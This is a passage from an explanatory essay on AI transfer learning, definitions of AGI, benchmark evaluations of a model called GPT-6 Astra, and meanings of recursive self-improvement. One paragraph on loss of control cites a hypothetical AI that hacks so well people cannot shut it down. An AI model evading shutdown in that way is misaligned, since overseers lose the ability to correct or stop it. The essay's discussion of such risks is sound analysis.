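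Bringing out old knowledge could also count as transfer. Perhaps the puzzles taught the model to work carefully through a problem, and that habit is useful in mathematics as well. A better test is a subject that was rare in pretraining, where there is less old knowledge to bring out. Yang, Wang and colleagues think this was the case for their logic problems and puzzles. Training on other subjects raised those scores by only 2 to 13 points, while training on the subject itself raised them by 27 to 77. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly reports that mathematics, programming and science gained from training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gained little.

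The science column has a different problem, which is that the model scored worse than guessing both before and after training. The test, GPQA, is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, presumably because many of its answers weren't in a usable form, and gained 9 points to reach 19.6% after training on mathematics.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained models on 1,000 problems from each of six subjects in turn. Mathematics was easy to improve by training on other subjects, but it was among the least helpful subjects to train on overall. Practice with tables raised scores on simulation problems, in which the model has to predict what a process will do, by 14.6 points, while practice with mathematics raised them by 5.0. The researchers then wrote a program that trains the model more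 often on the subjects it estimates will help the others, based on whether those subjects change the model's parameters in similar directions. Average scores were up to 2.8 points higher than with a program that chose subjects only by how fast the model was learning them.

### Between robots

Robot data is expensive to collect because a person usually has to steer the robot through each task. Developers would need much less of it if one robot could learn from another's experience or from videos of people.

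Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot could learn from videos of people. They recorded three to five hours of video for each of four household tasks, using cameras on the workers' heads and wrists, and trained a robot's control model on a mixture of this video and robot data. Each task involved something that only the videos covered. For example, the robot data included putting eggs into cartons, but not sorting them by colour. Without the videos, the robot chose cartons more or less at random and put 57% of the eggs in the right one; training with the videos raised this to 78%. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new kinds of object rose from 53% to 63%.

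The videos helped only when the model had already trained on a wide enough range of robots, places and tasks. As that range grew, the model's internal representations of human hands and robot arms became more alike. These results are some of the best evidence that breadth can produce transfer, as the transfer-based definition assumes.

Transfer often depends partly on how engineers format the data. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 6,000 demonstrations from one robot and 130 from another, then tested on four new tasks with the second robot. The designers used a common format to describe both robots' movements. Versions that lacked all or part of that format succeeded only 7.5% and 12.5% of the time.

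*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) provides a real version of the invented task C. The team taught 16 simulated robots to walk, most with four legs and some with two, using recordings in which 70% of the movements came from early, clumsy attempts. They compared one model for all the robots with a separate model for each. The average reward was similar, at 39.4 with separate models and 37.6 with the shared one, because large gains for some robots were offset by large losses for others. The four-legged Unitree Go2 rose from 13.8 to 52.4, and three other four-legged robots also gained more than 10 points. The two-legged Unitree H1 fell from 54.5 to 6.0, and its relative the G1 fell from 78.9 to 0.9.

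Abe and colleagues attribute this to gradient conflict. Four-legged robots supplied most of the data, so updates to the shared parameters favored them. Updating the model separately for groups of similarly built robots reduced the conflict and improved results by up to 39.8%. When the data contained only recordings of skilled walking, the shared model did no better or worse than the separate ones. The researchers also pretrained a model on all the robots except one and fine-tuned it on that one. In the three cases they show, two of them with two-legged robots, the held-out robot learned faster than it did from scratch. Pretraining on other robots can therefore help a robot even when sharing a model with them hurts it.

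### Forgetting

Most of the models described so far learned their tasks together or learned only one new thing. An AGI that keeps learning for years would also have to retain what it already knows. A simple experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows why this is difficult. They trained a small network on 20 tasks in sequence, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle. With five passes through each task's data, its average accuracy at the end was 43%. The same network reached 89% when the examples from all 20 tasks were shuffled together, so it had enough capacity for all of them, and its lower accuracy came from learning them one at a time.

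Twenty separate networks, one for each angle, scored 67%. They could not forget earlier angles because they shared no parameters. In this experiment, sharing parameters was much better than keeping the tasks apart when the data was mixed, and much worse when the tasks came one after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato brought the score back up to 89% with a method that stores some examples from each old task and changes any update that would make the network worse on them.

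Language models have a milder form of the same difficulty. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained their model on one subject and then another, for every ordered pair of four subjects. Accuracy fell most in science, from 38.3% after training on science to 25.4%, about what guessing would give, after further training on mathematics. When mathematics came first, science accuracy was 40.8%. Averaged over the twelve pairs, accuracy on the earlier subject fell 2.3 points after training on the later one, and accuracy on the later subject was 1.2 points lower than if the model had learned it alone.

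A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored higher than models trained on a single subject in logic (95.4% against 88.1%) and science (40.0% against 38.3%), but about 2 points lower in mathematics. Developers can therefore prevent much of the forgetting by continuing to train on old material. But they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again, and a system that has to repeat old training whenever it learns something new isn't accumulating knowledge the way people do.

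### Do current models meet the third condition?

Current models clearly show positive transfer, if that means earlier learning makes new tasks easier. A pretrained model can learn from a few hundred thousand characters what would otherwise take hundreds of millions, and a robot can learn to sort eggs from five hours of video. The evidence is strongest for learning a new task from little data after very broad training, which is what the company needs its system to do with insurance claims.

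The evidence that particular skills help each other is much weaker. Some pairs of skills do, many have no measurable effect on each other, and a few interfere seriously. Some of the largest gains in language models seem to come from knowledge the models already had. A stricter version of the condition also requires new learning to leave old skills intact. Current training methods meet it only with help from stored examples or carefully mixed data. A released model with fixed parameters avoids forgetting only because it no longer learns.

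Most of the controlled experiments used language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Interference between languages declines as models grow, and transfer from human videos appeared only with broader training, so the leading models probably do better than these figures suggest. It is hard to say how much better, because measuring a transfer matrix for a leading model would require training it many times on different subjects, and a single training run is already very expensive.

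## How do other definitions of AGI differ, and what verdicts do they give?

Several rival definitions of AGI avoid the work of measuring transfer because they are based on what a finished model can do. Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions partly by whether they require an AGI to do certain tasks or to learn them.

Both ideas are about as old as the term. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, for systems that could replace people in any operation that needs human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same name in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book's definition included learning to solve problems that systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation".

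### A score across every environment

The most general definition is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Υ(*π*) is the agent's intelligence score. The agent, *π*, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, *μ*, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an agent that notices the bias will do better.

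*E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ* over unlimited time. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Σ adds up the results for every environment in *E*.

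Because there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have equal weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

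The weights strongly affect what the score measures. An environment that needs a program 1,000 bits longer than another's gets less than 1/10<sup>300</sup> of the other's weight. Sorting insurance claims probably needs a long program, because it involves language, cars and dishonest customers, so skill at it would hardly change the score. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million.

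Nobody can compute the score exactly, because nobody can compute *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore develops an approximation for practical tests.

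The formula takes no account of how an agent works or how much compute it uses, and it sets no threshold score for AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat the lack of a threshold as an advantage because it lets them describe intelligence as a continuum without fixing exactly where AGI begins. They add that the formula properly applies to a model's design and training algorithm, not to a trained model whose parameters no longer change. The transfer-based definition doesn't specify which of the two it applies to.

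### Efficiency of learning, and the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet objected that high benchmark scores measure skill. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise.

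Suppose two people reach the same standard at shogi, one after 50 games and the other after 500. Chollet's definition counts the first as more intelligent, but by a smaller margin if she already played chess, because Chollet wants to separate the ability to learn from prior knowledge. The transfer-based definition instead counts the help she got from chess as part of what makes her intelligence general.

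ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In each puzzle in its first two tests, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it.

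ARC-AGI-3 uses games without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's results show how quickly models improved:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
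| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of GPT-6's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the largest GPT-6 model scores 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness. Burnell and colleagues make a case for testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model then becomes more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

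Before launching the games, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them and recorded how many actions they took. With the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn efficiently within a new game, but weaker evidence that it meets Chollet's definition, because the action count leaves out everything it learned in training. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage from training by building games that require only basic knowledge almost everyone has.

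The games are also a small part of what people can learn, and they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires neither learning nor transfer. The charter doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, or whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most wages. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more demanding version, in which AI automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

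Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that the charter's definition describes the state of the world more than a property of an AI system. Medical researchers, for example, sometimes run large experiments on people. In their view, society shouldn't let an AI do this on its own authority, so AI could not fully replace those researchers however capable it became. People also move into work that AI has not yet automated, which changes the work on which AI and humans are compared.

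Astra's scores on tests that resemble office work suggest that it would often fail if a company left it to work alone. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on the complex professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. None of these figures compares Astra with people doing the same work, so they don't show whether it outperforms them.

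Ngo has proposed grading AGI by the length of job it can do. A "1-month-AGI", in AISafety.info's account, can do things like develop new apps. Astra's grade would depend heavily on the success rate required. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), it can independently do jobs of up to 12 hours if the required success rate is 50%, but only 70 minutes if it is 80%. Huxiu also describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

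Executives have been more confident. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era when the company launched Astra, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, soon declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Brockman told reporters that AGI had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

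### Comparison with people

Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, grade a system by how well it does a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The tasks include learning new skills, as *Defining AI Agents* notes, but a system doesn't need a robot body. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging".

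The levels are easier to understand than to apply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of tests should look like without supplying one. A system's level also depends on which people it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" to mean median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with "Competent". The median person can't translate English into Hindi at all, so even a poor translation program would beat that standard, while the median professional translator is much harder to beat. By their own standard, Genewein and colleagues think current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

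Burnell and colleagues propose a more exact way to make such comparisons. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and report where the system ranked among them on each faculty. A system that fell below the human median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues have no results for current models, partly because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition are scarce.

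Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do give scores. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they base their tests on a widely used theory of human intelligence. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
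| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total is a percentage, and 100% means AGI. Reaching 100% requires mastery of every ability on the list, which most graduates would probably not have. The tests exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so even a perfect score would not predict how many jobs the system could do. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website listed no score for any model newer than GPT-5.

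### Why an average can mislead

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. AI researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the ten separate scores along with the total.

The total also depends on the weights. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%. If storing memories counted for nothing, it would rise to 63%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using an ordinary average, because strength in one ability then makes up for failure in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would avoid this, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5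 zero and hide the progress between them.

Developers can partly make up for a weak ability with a strong one. For example, if a model can't retain last week's work, they can put the whole record of it in the model's input at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues think this workaround takes a lot of computation and will fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. It can also make a system look more general than it is, since a test that fits into one session won't reveal the missing memory.

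Performance can be just as uneven within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly but give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

One system can save much more work than another with the same average accuracy. Suppose two systems each sort 1,000 insurance claims and get 950 right. If the first makes all its mistakes on handwritten forms, the company can give those forms to its staff and trust the rest. But someone has to check all 1,000 claims from the second system if its mistakes are unpredictable.

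### Is there a threshold at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of general ability should be treated as a milestone. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. The explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the weapon soon affected the war. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important. Businesses have to build products, train staff and reorganise before a new technology changes the economy, and with electricity and computing this took decades.

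Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about loss of control. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is its ability to change the world. People decide how much power to give a system, so they see no level of capability at which humans must lose control. One reply is that a system might gain power without permission. AISafety.info describes a hypothetical AI so good at hacking that people can't shut it down. Such an AI would undermine the distinction between capability and power, but it wouldn't have to be an AGI, so the important threshold would be hacking ability.

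Their forecast of slow change is also open to dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to a longer essay by the same two researchers, emphasises how different superintelligent AI could be from earlier technologies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and businesses might adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity. Even so, Genewein and colleagues doubt that AGI would bring a single great change and think a series of changes may be more likely. Someone can therefore expect AI to transform society quickly without believing in an AGI threshold.

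Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI. In their view, a useful goal for AI research has to be achievable, consistent and possible to assess. They think Legg and Hutter's definition is unachievable, because no finite system could do well in every environment. They call the Hendrycks definition inconsistent, because it treats human intelligence as general, and they think the charter's list of valuable work is too open-ended to assess. Their alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to outperform humans at anything humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

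Legg and Hutter's formula can still rank systems even if none could reach the top of its scale. The complaint about consistency is mostly about the word "general", and a badly named definition can still sort systems reliably. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name matters because it encourages researchers to try to copy humans. But their alternative is also hard to assess, because they leave "useful" undefined and because confirming that a system can learn to beat people at anything they do would take an endless series of tests.

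A threshold can be useful without marking a sudden change. Many countries treat people as adults at 18, though nothing abrupt happens on that birthday. But everyone can agree on how to measure age, whereas people looking at the same model disagree about whether it is AGI. Huxiu takes the disagreement over Astra as evidence that AGI has not arrived, reasoning that a real breakthrough would have ended the argument. That inference works only if AGI would be obvious, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

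### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a convenient test case because several organisations have assessed it against definitions of AGI, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer-based: many tasks, learning and positive transfer | Learns unfamiliar games as it plays, but the notation it invents for one does not carry over to later tasks | Yes on a lenient reading; no if learning has to last |
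| Legg and Hutter: performance in all computable environments | Nobody can compute the score | No verdict, since there is no pass mark |
| Chollet and ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Not established, because the games cover few human skills |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most valuable work | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Probably not |
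| DeepMind's 2023 levels: comparison with skilled adults | Excellent at mathematics, less reliable at office work | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" not established |
| DeepMind's 2026 usage: median human level on most cognitive tasks | Genewein and colleagues consider current models not yet general enough | No, in their judgement |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | No published profile | No verdict |
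| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten equally weighted abilities | No published score, and a maximum of 90% without long-term memory | Unknown; no if it still can't store long-term memories |

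## What counts as recursive self-improvement?

People disagree about the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) almost as much as they do about AGI. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI saw "early signs" of it in existing systems. Both companies were describing AI that writes much of their code, so they probably disagreed more about the term than about the technology.

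### The history of the idea

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion doesn't follow if better designs become progressively harder to find.

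Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of prediction, with being the first to discuss hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI, in 1985. Every doubling takes the same time in exponential growth, while in the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth each takes half as long as the one before. If AI's abilities doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, they would double infinitely many times within two years. Growth in real systems usually slows long before that.

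The phrase "recursive self-improvement" probably comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who began writing about the idea in 2001. He proposed a "seed AI", which programmers would design to understand and modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that in Yudkowsky's sense, self-improvement has to increase the system's capacity to improve itself. A program that rewrites its chess module will play better chess but won't get better at rewriting programs. If it rewrites the part of itself that writes code, its next rewrite may be better.

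Many other terms followed. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes 28 publications, starting with Good's, and finds that most of their terms were never used outside the publication that introduced them.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave self-improvement a strict mathematical form. His hypothetical "Gödel machine" may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change helps.

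Suppose a Gödel machine earns a point for every list it alphabetizes before a deadline. Its programmers give it a solver that sorts lists by comparing every item with every other. They also give it axioms and a proof searcher that runs alongside the solver. The axioms are formal statements describing the hardware, both programs, the scoring rule and whatever the programmers know about the lists to come.

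The proof searcher tries possible proofs one after another until it proves that installing some piece of replacement code now will earn more points by the deadline than leaving the machine as it is and continuing to search. Suppose the machine sorts a list of 1,000 items by comparing every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 10,000. If enough time remains to make up for the installation, a proof exists, and the machine installs the better method once the searcher finds it.

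The replacement code can also change the proof searcher, which could make later improvements easier to find. Because the proof compares installing the code with continuing to search, the machine won't install a small improvement if its axioms imply that waiting for a larger one would score higher. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite is optimal, given the axioms and the scoring rule.

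A proof searcher that tries every possibility is too slow to be practical. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 bits, and a proof about a whole AI system would be far longer. Genewein and colleagues add that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can do. Schmidhuber named the machine after these theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves some true statements unprovable from those axioms. Some helpful changes may therefore be impossible to prove helpful, so the machine would never make them.

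AI systems can now prove very hard theorems, but better theorem-proving would not solve the main practical problem, which is that someone has to supply the premises. Suppose the proposed change is a new mixture of training data for a language model. Whether it helps depends on the contents of trillions of words of text and on what users will ask, and nobody has axioms that describe those, so researchers train a small model on the new mixture and test it.

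The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, similarly modifies its own code and tests the modified versions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how it keeps an archive of different versions so that it can build on several of them. Testing makes self-modification practical but does not provide Schmidhuber's guarantee, because a change that helps on the test tasks may do harm elsewhere.

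### Four things people call recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber both imagined a program that edits itself. People now also use "RSI" for much less ambitious processes, or for ones that involve a whole company.

A model can revise its own output, for example by criticising the first draft of an essay and writing a better one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement because the change doesn't last beyond the session. The model will start its next essay with the same faults. The improvement can also be superficial. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describe a study of literary translation in which revision by nine models mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less for accuracy. Revising an output doesn't make the next improvement easier unless someone saves the result and uses it,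 perhaps as training data.

A system can also improve its tools, stored notes or training data. These changes last, but they don't always help the system make further improvements. A customer-service agent that writes itself better instructions for refunds will handle refunds better without becoming better at writing instructions. A coding agent that improves its code-editing tool, however, can use that tool to make its next change.

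*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* makes a similar distinction but sets a stricter standard. It calls many of these systems precursors to RSI because their rules for proposing, testing and selecting changes stay largely fixed. This standard may be too strict. Sunehag (2026) observes in *From Grind to Grasp* that a fixed program can run an improvement procedure stored as code, even while that code changes. A system with a fixed outer program can therefore still get better at improving itself.

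AI can also speed up human researchers, which makes the next improvement easier if each new model helps them more than the last one did. A new model that only has a more natural voice won't make them work any faster. The "self" that improves here is the whole arrangement of people, models and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts such arrangements as recursive self-improvement, but adds that a growing role for AI isn't enough to show that improvements are leading to further improvements.

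A common objection is that this use of the term covers far too much. Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, and Cunningham and colleagues note that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in some way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

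Finally, AI might do AI research without humans. Removing humans doesn't necessarily make the improvement more recursive. An automated laboratory could produce a series of models that are each better at conversation but no better at research, while human researchers could get much more research help from each new model. Many disagreements about RSI come from treating how much people do and whether one improvement helps with the next as the same question.

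### Design, data and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define RSI broadly as AI helping with its own research and development, which produces better AI that can help more. They say the "self" only means that the process feeds back into itself. The online post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* instead separates "easy" RSI, in which AI replaces human researchers, from "hard" RSI, in which an AI redesigns itself but keeps its memories and goals.

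Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms, each modelled on a way human abilities have grown. "Genetic" RSI improves the system's design, including its code, its training algorithm and the chips it runs on. Human genes change slowly, but an AI system can edit its own code quickly, so this mechanism may matter more for AI than it has for people in recent history. One design improvement can help produce the next. For example, a more efficient training algorithm could let researchers test more ideas with the same chips.

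"Memetic" RSI works through data, much as people build on textbooks and tools from earlier generations. Any output that saves effort later can contribute, including software, proofs and notes. In AlphaZero, for example, a network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from them to find better ones. Training on the results improved the network, so the next search started from better suggestions. AlphaZero reached superhuman play without any change to its design.

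"Cooperative" RSI works through division of labour. Genewein and colleagues remark that, even with all the right books, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food. Specialisation frees resources, and a group that uses them for growth and further specialisation can improve repeatedly. Today's groups of AI agents often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. Doubling the number of agents may finish a job sooner, but it doesn't by itself make the group better at improving.

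These mechanisms show what can improve, but they set no minimum amount of improvement. Genewein and colleagues say that weak forms of RSI, such as automated tuning of training settings, are arguably already happening. Under a definition this broad, a company's announcement that it has achieved RSI is weak evidence of how capable its AI is.

### Definitions that require autonomy

Anthropic's definition, by contrast, requires full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the company's June 2026 essay, describe a separate scenario in which AI companies become increasingly efficient while people still choose research directions and judge results. In his newsletter that month, Clark called autonomous design of a successor the "maximalist" version of RSI and a compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity the "prosaic" version. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had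 used "RSI" simply to mean AI speeding up AI research. An Anthropic employee could therefore have truthfully said that RSI had begun or that it had not, depending on the definition.

Helen Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, also requires autonomy. She told TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) that on the classic definition "there are no humans needed", so using AI tools for research doesn't qualify. That phrase can still mean several things. Toner herself refers to three milestones from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR:

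- Adequacy, when AI research could continue without people, however slowly.
- Parity, when removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the people.
- Supremacy, when research would go faster if the people left.

Taken literally, "no humans needed" describes adequacy. In April 2026, Cotra thought adequacy was likely within a couple of years and might already have arrived. But a laboratory at that stage might take a decade to do what its human staff could have done in a month. People who worry about RSI usually mean something closer to supremacy.

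*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI that creates a better AI, which creates an even better one, and so on. This definition is clearer than Anthropic's about the chain of successors, but less clear that people are not involved.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and define four narrower ones. A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes an input to it, as has long been true of AI. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, even if companies still employ the researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up without more human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion means that capabilities become infinite in finite time. Good's argument goes straight from something like automatable research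 to an explosion. Separate terms make it easier to see that automated research could also slow down.

### Recursive gain

Sunehag, also at Google DeepMind, defines RSI by how much work each improvement takes. "Recursive gain" is positive when a system helps build a successor that is better at the next round of improvement, meaning that the successor either needs less work for a similar step forward or gets further with the same resources. RSI requires such gains to continue from one successor to the next.

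Suppose a system needs 1,000 steps of computation to improve itself by a certain amount. The recursive gain is positive if its successor needs 800 steps to improve itself by the same amount, and negative if it needs 1,200, no matter how much better the successor is at everything else. Each reduction saves at least one step, so a process that starts at 1,000 steps can have at most 999 reductions. After that, recursive gain has to come from larger improvements.

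This definition is more exact than the others, but whether a project meets it depends on which work is counted. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and a million hours of chip time, and the next takes 500 and three million. Sunehag recommends counting human and machine work separately. If researchers' time limited the project, improvements will come faster even though each one takes more computation, so progress can accelerate without meeting his criterion.

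The definitions compare as follows:

| Source | What RSI requires | Can people still do part of the work? | Must one improvement help with the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | AI helps with AI research, and better AI helps more | Yes | Yes |
| Clark's "prosaic" version | A compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | AI designs and develops its successor autonomously | No | Not stated |
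| Toner | AI research that needs no humans | No | Not stated |
| Conitzer | A chain of AI systems, each creating a better one | Not stated | Each system must create a better one |
| Sunehag | Successors make comparable improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources | Yes | Yes, by enough to offset rising difficulty |

### How researchers use the term

Research papers are no more consistent. Chen, Wang and Qu collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026 and found a confusing vocabulary, including "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve". The largest group, 393 papers, was about systems that improve while in use, for instance by revising their answers or tools. Another 340 were about models that train on data or rewards they generate, and 318 were about judging whether something has improved. Only 139 were about AI doing AI research. The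 remaining 60 covered theory, limits and safety.

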